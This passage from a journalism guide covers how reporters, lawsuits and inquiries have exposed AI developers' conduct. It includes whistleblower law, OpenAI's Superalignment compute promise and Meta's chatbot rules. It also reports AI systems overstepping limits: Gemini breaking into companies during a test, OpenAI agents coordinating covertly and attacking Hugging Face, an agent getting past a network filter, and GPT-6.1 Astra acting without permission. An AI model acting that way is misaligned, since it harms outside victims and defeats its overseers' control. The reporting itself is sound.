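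Former staff could now criticise OpenAI without risking their shares, but they still had to keep its secrets. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. An engineer can say publicly that the company neglects safety, but may face a lawsuit for handing over the budget that proves it. General warnings give reporters little they can check, a problem Platformer summed up well in its headline *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

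Former staff also risk their careers, since only a few companies do this work. The Institute for Law & AI adds that spouses in the San Francisco area often both work in AI, so a whistleblower may put two jobs at risk. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the dismissal may still make her former colleagues less willing to speak.

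### What whistleblower law protects

The new American measures protect employees who report to officials and, in some cases, to managers inside the company, but none protects an employee who goes straight to a newspaper.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. The text on FindLaw does not mention the press. The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", which the act defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

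Only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can use this protection, and it is unclear how many people that includes. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed. Winshell (2025) criticizes these late amendments in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which would not deter a large company.

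That verdict is too harsh for other parts of the law. An employee who sues has to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. All employees can also report violations of the act itself, including materially false or misleading statements by a large developer about catastrophic risks or how it manages them. Of these laws, this provision comes closest to covering the Exxon pattern of saying one thing in private and another in public. But the act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

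**Federal law.** Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. The bill would go further, covering former employees and contractors. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it would also protect warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger without requiring a particular number of deaths.

Grassley tried to fast-track the bill in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, he and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, had offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported that the Senate had not taken up the defence bill by early November, after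 a vote to begin debate failed in July.

California's law could also lose force. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a House package would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, though no part of it had reached the House floor by mid-September.

**European Union.** The EU's AI Office opened a secure reporting channel in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports of breaches of the AI Act, with supporting documents, from people professionally connected to a developer. According to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, these include contractors, shareholders and board members as well as employees. Their protection from retaliation under the EU's Whistleblower Directive begins on 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*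 (2025).

The directive covers public disclosures only in limited circumstances, such as when the person has already reported the breach and nobody acted, or when the public is in imminent danger. A researcher in California would also have to find out whether European law applied to their employment.

Reporters should therefore tell sources to see a lawyer before handing anything over. Some sources may choose to report to an official first and let the reporter learn of it later. In the Exxon case, by contrast, officials learned of the documents from journalists.

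### Choosing what to test and whom to ask

A reporter should start with a public statement specific enough to be proved false, and ask what evidence would contradict it. A promise of money, staff, time or testing can be checked, while "We take safety seriously" is too vague. If the statement is about a released model, the reporter can test the model before approaching anyone inside the company.

A single authentic message can prove that a company knew something, as at Exxon, but chat messages are weaker evidence than memos of what most staff thought. People write far more chat messages than memos, often to complain or joke, so a source could collect fifty alarming ones from almost any large company.

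The safest people to approach first are those who can speak without breaking a promise, such as academic co-authors and officials. They can explain the technical terms and say who worked on what. The reporter should approach former staff next, preferably with specific questions about work they have described in public, and current staff last, never through company accounts or devices.

Reporters should tell every source what the article is about. Ken Croasdale, a retired ice engineer, and his colleagues complained that the Columbia reporter had described her subject too broadly. A source whose shares are at stake has an even stronger claim to that information than he did.

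The reporter should also ask each source how they know. People who attended the same meeting can corroborate what happened there, but several people who heard about it from one colleague count as one source. The reporter should then give the company enough time to answer specific questions, and describe the documents clearly enough for it to spot a mistake.

### Authenticating messages and deciding what to publish

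A screenshot is weak evidence by itself, because anyone can change the text of a web page in a browser and then take a picture of it. Several checks can make it much stronger:

- The source opens the conversation in the live account while the reporter watches, ideally in person, and scrolls well above and below the passage.
- A second participant, whom the first source did not suggest, shows the same messages from a different account.
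- The source supplies the original exported file, which contains exact times and account identifiers that a picture leaves out.
- The reporter compares those details with facts the source could not easily have looked up, such as who had joined a project that week.
- For an email sent outside the company, a technician checks its DKIM signature. This is a code the sender's mail server attaches, which can show that the message came from that server and that nobody has since changed the signed parts.

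The last check can fail if the company no longer publishes the matching key. Chat messages usually have no equivalent signature, so verifying them depends more on a second participant.

Forgery is also easier than it was in 2015, because a language model can now write a convincing memo in a company's house style, using names and dates from the web. A plausible tone is therefore weak evidence that a document is genuine. So is a company's failure to challenge the document before publication, since companies often decline to comment on both genuine and false documents.

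A rival's leak is harder to detect, because every message in it may be real while the leaker has left out, for example, the reply in which a manager fixed the problem. The reporter should ask for the whole conversation, find out where the source works now and who would gain from the story, and look for someone in the conversation who has no connection to the rival. If the source refuses to provide the surrounding messages, the reporter should either tell readers so or not rely on the extract.

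Whether a reporter can safely publish a document in full depends on how many people had it. OpenAI's exit agreements were a good choice for Vox because the company used similar papers for many departing employees, so publishing one did not necessarily identify its source. Publishing a message sent to four people could identify the leaker immediately. Companies can also trace a leak by giving each recipient a slightly different text, in which case the reporter may have to paraphrase and keep the original for a court or an editor to inspect.

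The reporter should not publish passages that explain how to defeat a model's safeguards, or the names of junior staff. Publishing the messages surrounding a quoted one lets readers judge its context.

### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control future AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, mostly from the specialised chips that train and run AI models. In May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left.

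In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, published in Fortune on 21 May, Kahn (2024) reported that the team had never received that share. About half a dozen unnamed people who knew the team's work told him that OpenAI had given it far less in its regular computing budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. They said leaders had also routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between reviews. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn.

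His sources feared losing their jobs or their shares, because the exit agreements were still in force. Leike had already written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute", which supported their account but gave no figures. Five sources said the shortage worsened after Altman's dismissal and return. Another said the shortage had existed from the beginning, in which case it could not have been caused by Sutskever's vote to dismiss Altman.

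The main difficulty is that nobody had defined the promise. One source said the team was never told how to calculate the 20 per cent and described three possible readings. Suppose the computers OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. The readings would then require very different amounts:

| Reading | Units per year | Total over four years | Due by May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
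| 20 per cent every year | 20 | 80 | About 17 |
| 5 per cent every year | 5 | 20 | About 4 |
| Most of it in the last year | 1 or 2 for three years, then 14 to 17 | 20 | 1 or 2 |

All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never received close to 20 per cent of the July 2023 total. That would break the promise on the first reading, but on the other two nobody would have expected the team to receive that much by May 2024. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary on a news aggregator. That share would satisfy the last reading, but only until OpenAI disbanded the team.

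The comparison also depends on which total the percentage is taken from. If the New Yorker's figure is a share of all the computing power OpenAI had at the time, and that total had tripled since July 2023, 2 per cent would be 6 units a year, more than the 5 units on the second reading. A reporter with an authentic budget spreadsheet could therefore still get the story wrong by comparing its figures with the wrong total.

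OpenAI disbanded the team with more than three of the four years remaining, which is the strongest evidence that it abandoned the original plan. OpenAI could answer that it continued the work elsewhere. In the summer of 2024 Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. That covers more than one team's work, so checking the commitment would also require a list of the projects OpenAI counted as safety.

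| Record | What it would settle | Who holds it | Without a subpoena? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The July 2023 announcement | The exact wording of the promise | Anyone | Yes |
| Drafts and approvals of the announcement | What the 20 per cent meant, and whether anyone had planned for it | OpenAI's research, communications and legal staff | Only from a source, and lawyers' advice may be privileged |
| Chip inventory and cloud contracts at July 2023 | The total from which to calculate 20 per cent | OpenAI and its suppliers, mainly Microsoft | Unlikely, though analysts can estimate it |
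| Quarterly computing budgets | How much managers allocated to the team | OpenAI managers | Possibly, from someone who took part |
| Usage logs | How much the team actually used | OpenAI and perhaps its suppliers | Very unlikely |
| Requests for extra capacity and the replies | Who refused, when and why | OpenAI's chat and email systems, unless it has deleted them | Accounts from former staff, or copies if someone takes the risk |
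| Board papers | Whether directors knew of the shortfall | OpenAI and possibly former directors | Possibly, from a former director |
| Accounts from McGrew, Murati, Sutskever and Leike | The reasons for the decisions | Those four people | Yes, if they agree to talk |

The easiest step is to ask OpenAI how much computing power it had secured by July 2023 and how much of it the team used. Those two figures could settle most of the question without revealing how the company trains its models. If it refuses, the budgets are the best records to look for, because managers discussed them every quarter and several people probably remember the figures. Former staff could give a range from memory without handing over a file, although the figures may still be confidential.

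Officials could demand the remaining records. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), state attorneys general obtained commitments from OpenAI on safety and security decisions when it restructured. They therefore have reason to ask how it keeps its safety promises. Congress may ask too. After Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, incoming committee chairs promised oversight of AI companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

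SB 53 would help less, because it did not exist in 2023 and its good-faith exemption could protect a company that made such a promise sincerely and later changed its mind. To show that OpenAI never meant to keep its promise, an investigator would need the drafts of the announcement and the first budget that followed it. If managers had set no computing power aside by the autumn of 2023, the company would have to explain what it had meant by its July promise.

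## What press reports, lawsuits and official inquiries have revealed about AI developers

The budgets that would show whether OpenAI kept its promise to its Superalignment team are still private. Two of the four people best placed to explain them, Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, have since given depositions, but in a lawsuit that Elon Musk brought over a different promise. Lawsuits have generally brought out the fullest documents and testimony from the most senior people, but only on the subjects in dispute. News of dangerous incidents has mostly come from journalists, victims and the companies themselves.

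### Meta's rules for its chatbots

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, gives the staff and contractors who train its chatbots an internal rulebook called *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. On 14 August 2025, Reuters revealed in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* that the rulebook allowed the bots to flirt with children, give false medical information and write a paragraph arguing that black people are less intelligent than white people.

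Meta's rulebook for its chatbots was more than 200 pages long. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters story, the document recorded the approval of Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist. That makes it stronger evidence than Joseph Carlson's draft "Exxon Position", because nobody has shown that Exxon approved the draft.

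Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, confirmed that the document was genuine. He called the passages about children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and Meta deleted them after Reuters sent its questions. Meta's legal and policy staff had approved the rules, so it is hard to see how they could be inconsistent with policy. Stone may have meant that Meta had a separate ban on sexual role play with minors, in which case its staff were working from contradictory rules.

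Meta revised the rules before the report was published, but only because a reporter had asked about them. Senator Markey's office was therefore slightly unfair when it argued in a letter to Meta that the company had not revised them until the report made them public. Stone said Meta had not revised the other passages Reuters raised. The company declined to provide the new version, so readers cannot check what replaced the old one.

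The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's bots flirted with teenagers, and the document showed that the company's rules permitted this. It does not show how often the bots did what the rules allowed. Reuters did not say when staff wrote the passages, so the time between the decision and its exposure is unknown.

### Gemini's visits to three companies

In May 2026, Google's Gemini model broke into the systems of three companies during a test of its hacking ability. Irregular, an Israeli firm that runs such tests, had told the model to get information from a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. The test system should have been cut off from the internet, but Irregular had set it up wrongly. In one run, Gemini guessed a password. In two others, it found and used login details that other companies had left in public repositories.

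Irregular told Google about the breaches in late July, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Google informed the three companies and the federal authorities, but it confirmed the incidents publicly only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Google's explanation, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, was that the intrusions had done no harm and Gemini had stopped each time it found that it was in a real system, so the company did not count them as a failure of the model to follow human intentions.

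Google also compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. The comparison is weak because companies that offer bounties invite people to look, and Google did not claim that these three had done so. Google's judgement that there was no harm is difficult to check while the companies remain unnamed. Anthropic had used the same contractor, and on 30 July it disclosed that its own models had entered three organisations' systems during tests going back to April. Google therefore had a rival's disclosure to follow within days of learning what Gemini had done.

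Retellings soon went beyond the known facts. The Hindustan Times headline *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* described the victims as AI companies, although Google had not said what business they were in.

No document accompanied this story, and the most senior person quoted was Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president for security engineering. But at least five parties outside Google knew: Irregular, the three companies and the authorities. A reporter is more likely to confirm something that so many people know than to obtain a memo sent to four colleagues.

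### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said on the record that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In tests, it had sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe.

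Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a trade-off behind the result. The new model was better at finishing difficult tasks, but OpenAI found it hard to encourage that persistence without also encouraging the model to ignore limits. The company planned to investigate the cause, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reported that OpenAI would keep the underlying model and train it further.

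The public learned of this decision remarkably quickly, before it could have used the model. Jain's account is credible because it embarrassed OpenAI on the eve of its annual developer conference. But the facts came from the company, without scores. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* noted that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, and that the Journal had not said which ones. Readers cannot tell how much worse it did. Outsiders also couldn't test the unreleased model, which would have been the best independent check on OpenAI's claims.

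### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI, gave it $38 million and left in 2018. In February 2024, when he already had his own AI company, xAI, he sued OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. He accused them of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit.

Thousands of pages of evidence became public in January 2026. According to *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026), they included parts of the 2025 depositions of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Murati and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former directors who helped dismiss Altman in 2023, also testified. These transcripts partly make up for the lack of a written report on his dismissal.

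*Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reported that the two sides put hundreds of pages of private emails, texts and meeting notes in evidence at the trial, which began on 27 April. They had also agreed on a 56-paragraph statement of undisputed facts about OpenAI's history. Reporters rarely get an agreed account like this from two sources who are hostile to each other.

One exhibit was a private journal that Brockman had kept. The Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* says that nobody knew it existed until January. In November 2017, Brockman and Sutskever were considering whether to promise Musk that OpenAI would remain a non-profit. Brockman wrote that they could not say so, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A B-corp is a business that commits itself to a social purpose as well as to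 profit.

In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking and printed longer extracts, much as ExxonMobil had posted the documents behind the 2015 series. OpenAI was clearly right about one passage. Musk's court filing said he had insisted that OpenAI remain "essentially" philanthropic, but the notes of the September 2017 call show nearly the opposite. In the notes, he asks how to turn the non-profit into a B-corp or an ordinary company that would be essentially philanthropic.

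The context only partly helps Brockman. OpenAI said that Brockman and Sutskever thought it would be deceptive to accept Musk's terms and change the structure later, so they never accepted. The line about a lie fits that explanation because it gives a reason not to make the promise. But the same extracts include "the true answer is that we want him out" and a prediction that Musk could correctly say they had not been honest with him in the end. OpenAI's version also has an ellipsis in the middle of the entry.

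Even a source with no motive to distort quotations can misreport them. Fortune (2026) placed Brockman's remark about "a very nasty fight" days after the one about honesty, but OpenAI's extract puts them next to each other. Fortune also quoted a line that OpenAI had not printed, in which Brockman wrote that it "would be nice to be making the billions". Samuel Brunson, a law professor, told the magazine that such remarks prove less than they seem to. A non-profit may earn profits as long as it does not distribute them to shareholders, and OpenAI's non-profit still existed.

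**Murati's deposition.** Murati had not responded to Kahn's questions in 2024, but in Musk's case she had to answer. Futurism's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* summarised the deposition video shown in court in May 2026. Murati said Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she said no.

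Her answer is good evidence that Altman gave her wrong information about a safety review, but it does not prove that he knew it was wrong. Financial Express' *'My concern with Sam was…': Mira Murati testifies against Sam Altman* reports her testimony that her concerns were about management and that she had supported his return, so she was not simply hostile to him. She also criticised the directors, saying their handling of his dismissal caused "complete and utter chaos". Colleagues might have told a reporter the same story about the safety board, but they could not have given readers Murati's own sworn account.

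On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury took about 90 minutes to find that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that he had missed a three-year deadline and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, whom the jury was only advising, accepted its finding. Under the verdict form, jurors had to stop once they decided that a claim was late, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. No court has therefore decided whether OpenAI broke its founding promise.

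Musk said he would appeal, but by August he had not done so, because the judge had not yet issued a separate final judgment on those claims. The rest of the case concerns competition law, including Microsoft's exclusive supply of computing power to OpenAI. Records about that supply might show how much capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023, the figure needed to check its 20 per cent promise. In July 2026 the judge sent all the parties to a mediator. The talks are confidential, and a settlement would probably prevent a second trial and the release of the exhibits that would come with it.

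### Where the training data came from

Authors who sued over the use of their books obtained a different kind of record. Meta's researchers had said in their 2023 paper on the first Llama model that they trained it partly on Books3, a dataset of books copied from a pirate site. So outsiders knew something about the data, but not who had approved using such sources or what staff thought of it.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, filings that became public in January 2025 included internal discussions of LibGen, an online library of pirated books. According to one memo, Meta's AI team had approval to use LibGen after staff took the question to "MZ", meaning chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. Judge Vince Chhabria refused Meta's request to keep much of this material sealed, writing that the company was trying to avoid bad publicity, not protect business secrets. In June 2025 he ruled for Meta on the main copyright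 question, but said that the authors who sued had made the wrong arguments.

Judge William Alsup's ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, issued the same week, described how Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded at least five million pirated books from LibGen in June 2021. Alsup decided that training a model on books was lawful, but that this did not excuse building a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic agreed that September to settle the case for $1.5 billion.

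Chhabria's refusal to seal the papers mattered more to the public than his final ruling. If he had sealed them, they could have stayed out of public view for years after the case, as Frank Sprow's memo did.

### What the companies reported themselves

Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, disclosed the largest known incident on 16 July 2026, saying someone had attacked it a few days earlier. Four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, were probably responsible and had done it during a cybersecurity test.

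On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own. METR found that about 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were trying more to find out how the test was scored than to steal the answers.

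No reporter could have made those counts from interviews. They depend on the agents' logs, much as Supran and Oreskes's count depended on ExxonMobil's documents, but METR had a far more complete record of a single event than the Harvard researchers had of thirty years. Outside investigators improve on a company's own account, but they still rely on the developer for access, so it matters what they could see and whether the developer had any say over what they published.

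According to Engadget, OpenAI revealed only later that its agents had also broken into RubyGems, a service for sharing software, in May, two months before they broke into Hugging Face. Readers of the first announcements in July could not have known about the earlier break-in.

OpenAI reported another incident within five days. On 20 September an agent in training, which should have had no internet access, got past the company's network filter and reached a public chatbot. Mint reported that monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that the training run did not stop until about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training and other work in which its most capable models used tools. Internal messages from that period would show who saw the alert and what they thought it meant.

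### Official inquiries

Officials have begun to ask questions, but they see the records from an inquiry before the public does, and sometimes the public never sees them.

In September 2025, four weeks after the Reuters article, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test chatbots that act as companions and how they protect children. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone. It used the same power on social media companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed a broader investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

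Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened a Senate inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident in September 2026, and a subcommittee scheduled a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", according to Asianet Newsable. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had sued OpenAI in June and later asked a court to bar it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. If that case survives, the state could use discovery to examine OpenAI's safety testing directly, which Musk's lawyers had little reason to do.

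In May 2024, the European Commission also ordered Microsoft, under threat of fines, to hand over internal documents on the risks of the AI features in its Bing search engine. Companies' answers to such requests normally stay confidential.

An Australian hearing in October 2026 concerned OpenAI's access to a portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Free Press Journal wrote that a model had accessed the health system's database, while Asianet Newsable mentioned only techniques directed at government systems. The difference matters to patients, since reaching a login page is much less serious than reading medical records. The government should have its own access records, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on OpenAI to find out which happened.

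### How long each disclosure took

No disclosure about an AI developer has taken anything like the 38 years between James Black's briefing and the first Exxon articles.

| What became known | Route | Event | Public | Months | Most senior people shown | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exxon's climate briefing | Press | July 1977 | September 2015 | 458 | Management committee | Published |
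| Brockman's doubts about the non-profit | Lawsuit | November 2017 | January 2026 | 98 | OpenAI's founders | Published |
| Anthropic's download of pirated books | Lawsuit | June 2021 | June 2025 | 48 | A founder | Quoted in a ruling |
| Sworn accounts of Altman's dismissal | Lawsuit | November 2023 | January 2026 | 26 | Chief executive and directors | Partial transcripts |
| Meta's approval of LibGen | Lawsuit | Spring 2023 | January 2025 | About 21 | Chief executive | Published in part |
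| Gemini's intrusions | Press | May 2026 | September 2026 | About 4 | None | None |
| Anthropic's intrusions | Company | From April 2026 | July 2026 | 3 to 4 | None | Company's account |
| Hugging Face attack, in detail | Company and outside groups | July 2026 | August 2026 | 1.5 | None | Reports published |
| Agent's contact with a public chatbot | Company | 20 September 2026 | 25 September 2026 | 0.2 | None | Company's account |
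| GPT-6.1 Astra's test results | Press, with the company | Not published | September 2026 | Unknown | Head of safety systems | None |
| Meta's chatbot rules | Press | Not published | August 2025 | Unknown | Chief ethicist, among those who approved | Quoted |

The delays in the table are short partly because it includes only incidents that have already come to light. OpenAI is only eleven years old, so it cannot yet have kept anything secret for 38 years, and a 2026 incident that is uncovered in 2040 would be missing from the table. An accurate average would have to include such cases.

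The pattern in the table is still unlikely to be accidental. Most of the incidents that became public within months had victims outside the company, who noticed the intrusion or had to be told about it. The decisions that took years to become public had no outsiders who would notice them or had to be told. Musk took part in some of the conversations about OpenAI's structure, but he could not have known what Brockman was writing in his journal.

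### What each route reached

Reporters uncovered the Meta rulebook, the Gemini intrusions and, earlier, OpenAI's exit agreements without any legal power to compel disclosure. Each company confirmed the main facts soon after reporters asked specific questions or published, which Exxon did not do in 2015. Reporters had genuine Meta and OpenAI documents, and Google knew that the victims and the authorities could contradict a denial. The reporting on GPT-6.1 Astra is only partly comparable, because the head of the team that had judged the model explained the decision herself.

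Only legal compulsion has revealed what AI executives wrote to each other or to themselves. A former Meta engineer might have described the argument about LibGen to a journalist, although probably not on the record. Only Brockman could have leaked his journal, because nobody else knew it existed. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley could have spoken about Altman's dismissal at any time, but in depositions they had to answer an opponent's follow-up questions.

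Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Altman have both publicly called for slower development because of the dangers, so what AI developers may be hiding is particular incidents, test results and decisions. Several of these have escaped reporters and lawyers alike:

- OpenAI's computing budgets for the Superalignment team.
- The names of the two evaluations on which GPT-6.1 Astra did worse, the scores, and the standard OpenAI had set before the tests.
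- Who wrote the passages on children in Meta's rulebook, and when.
- The companies that Gemini entered, and the version of the model that did it.

Google's decision is the closest case here to the unanswered question about Exxon. Someone at Google learned in late July that Gemini had broken into three companies, when the Hugging Face attack was already in the news. The company chose to tell the victims and the authorities but not the public. Google has given its reasons through spokespeople, but the messages in which its staff weighed those reasons would show whether anyone argued for disclosure and, if so, who overruled them.
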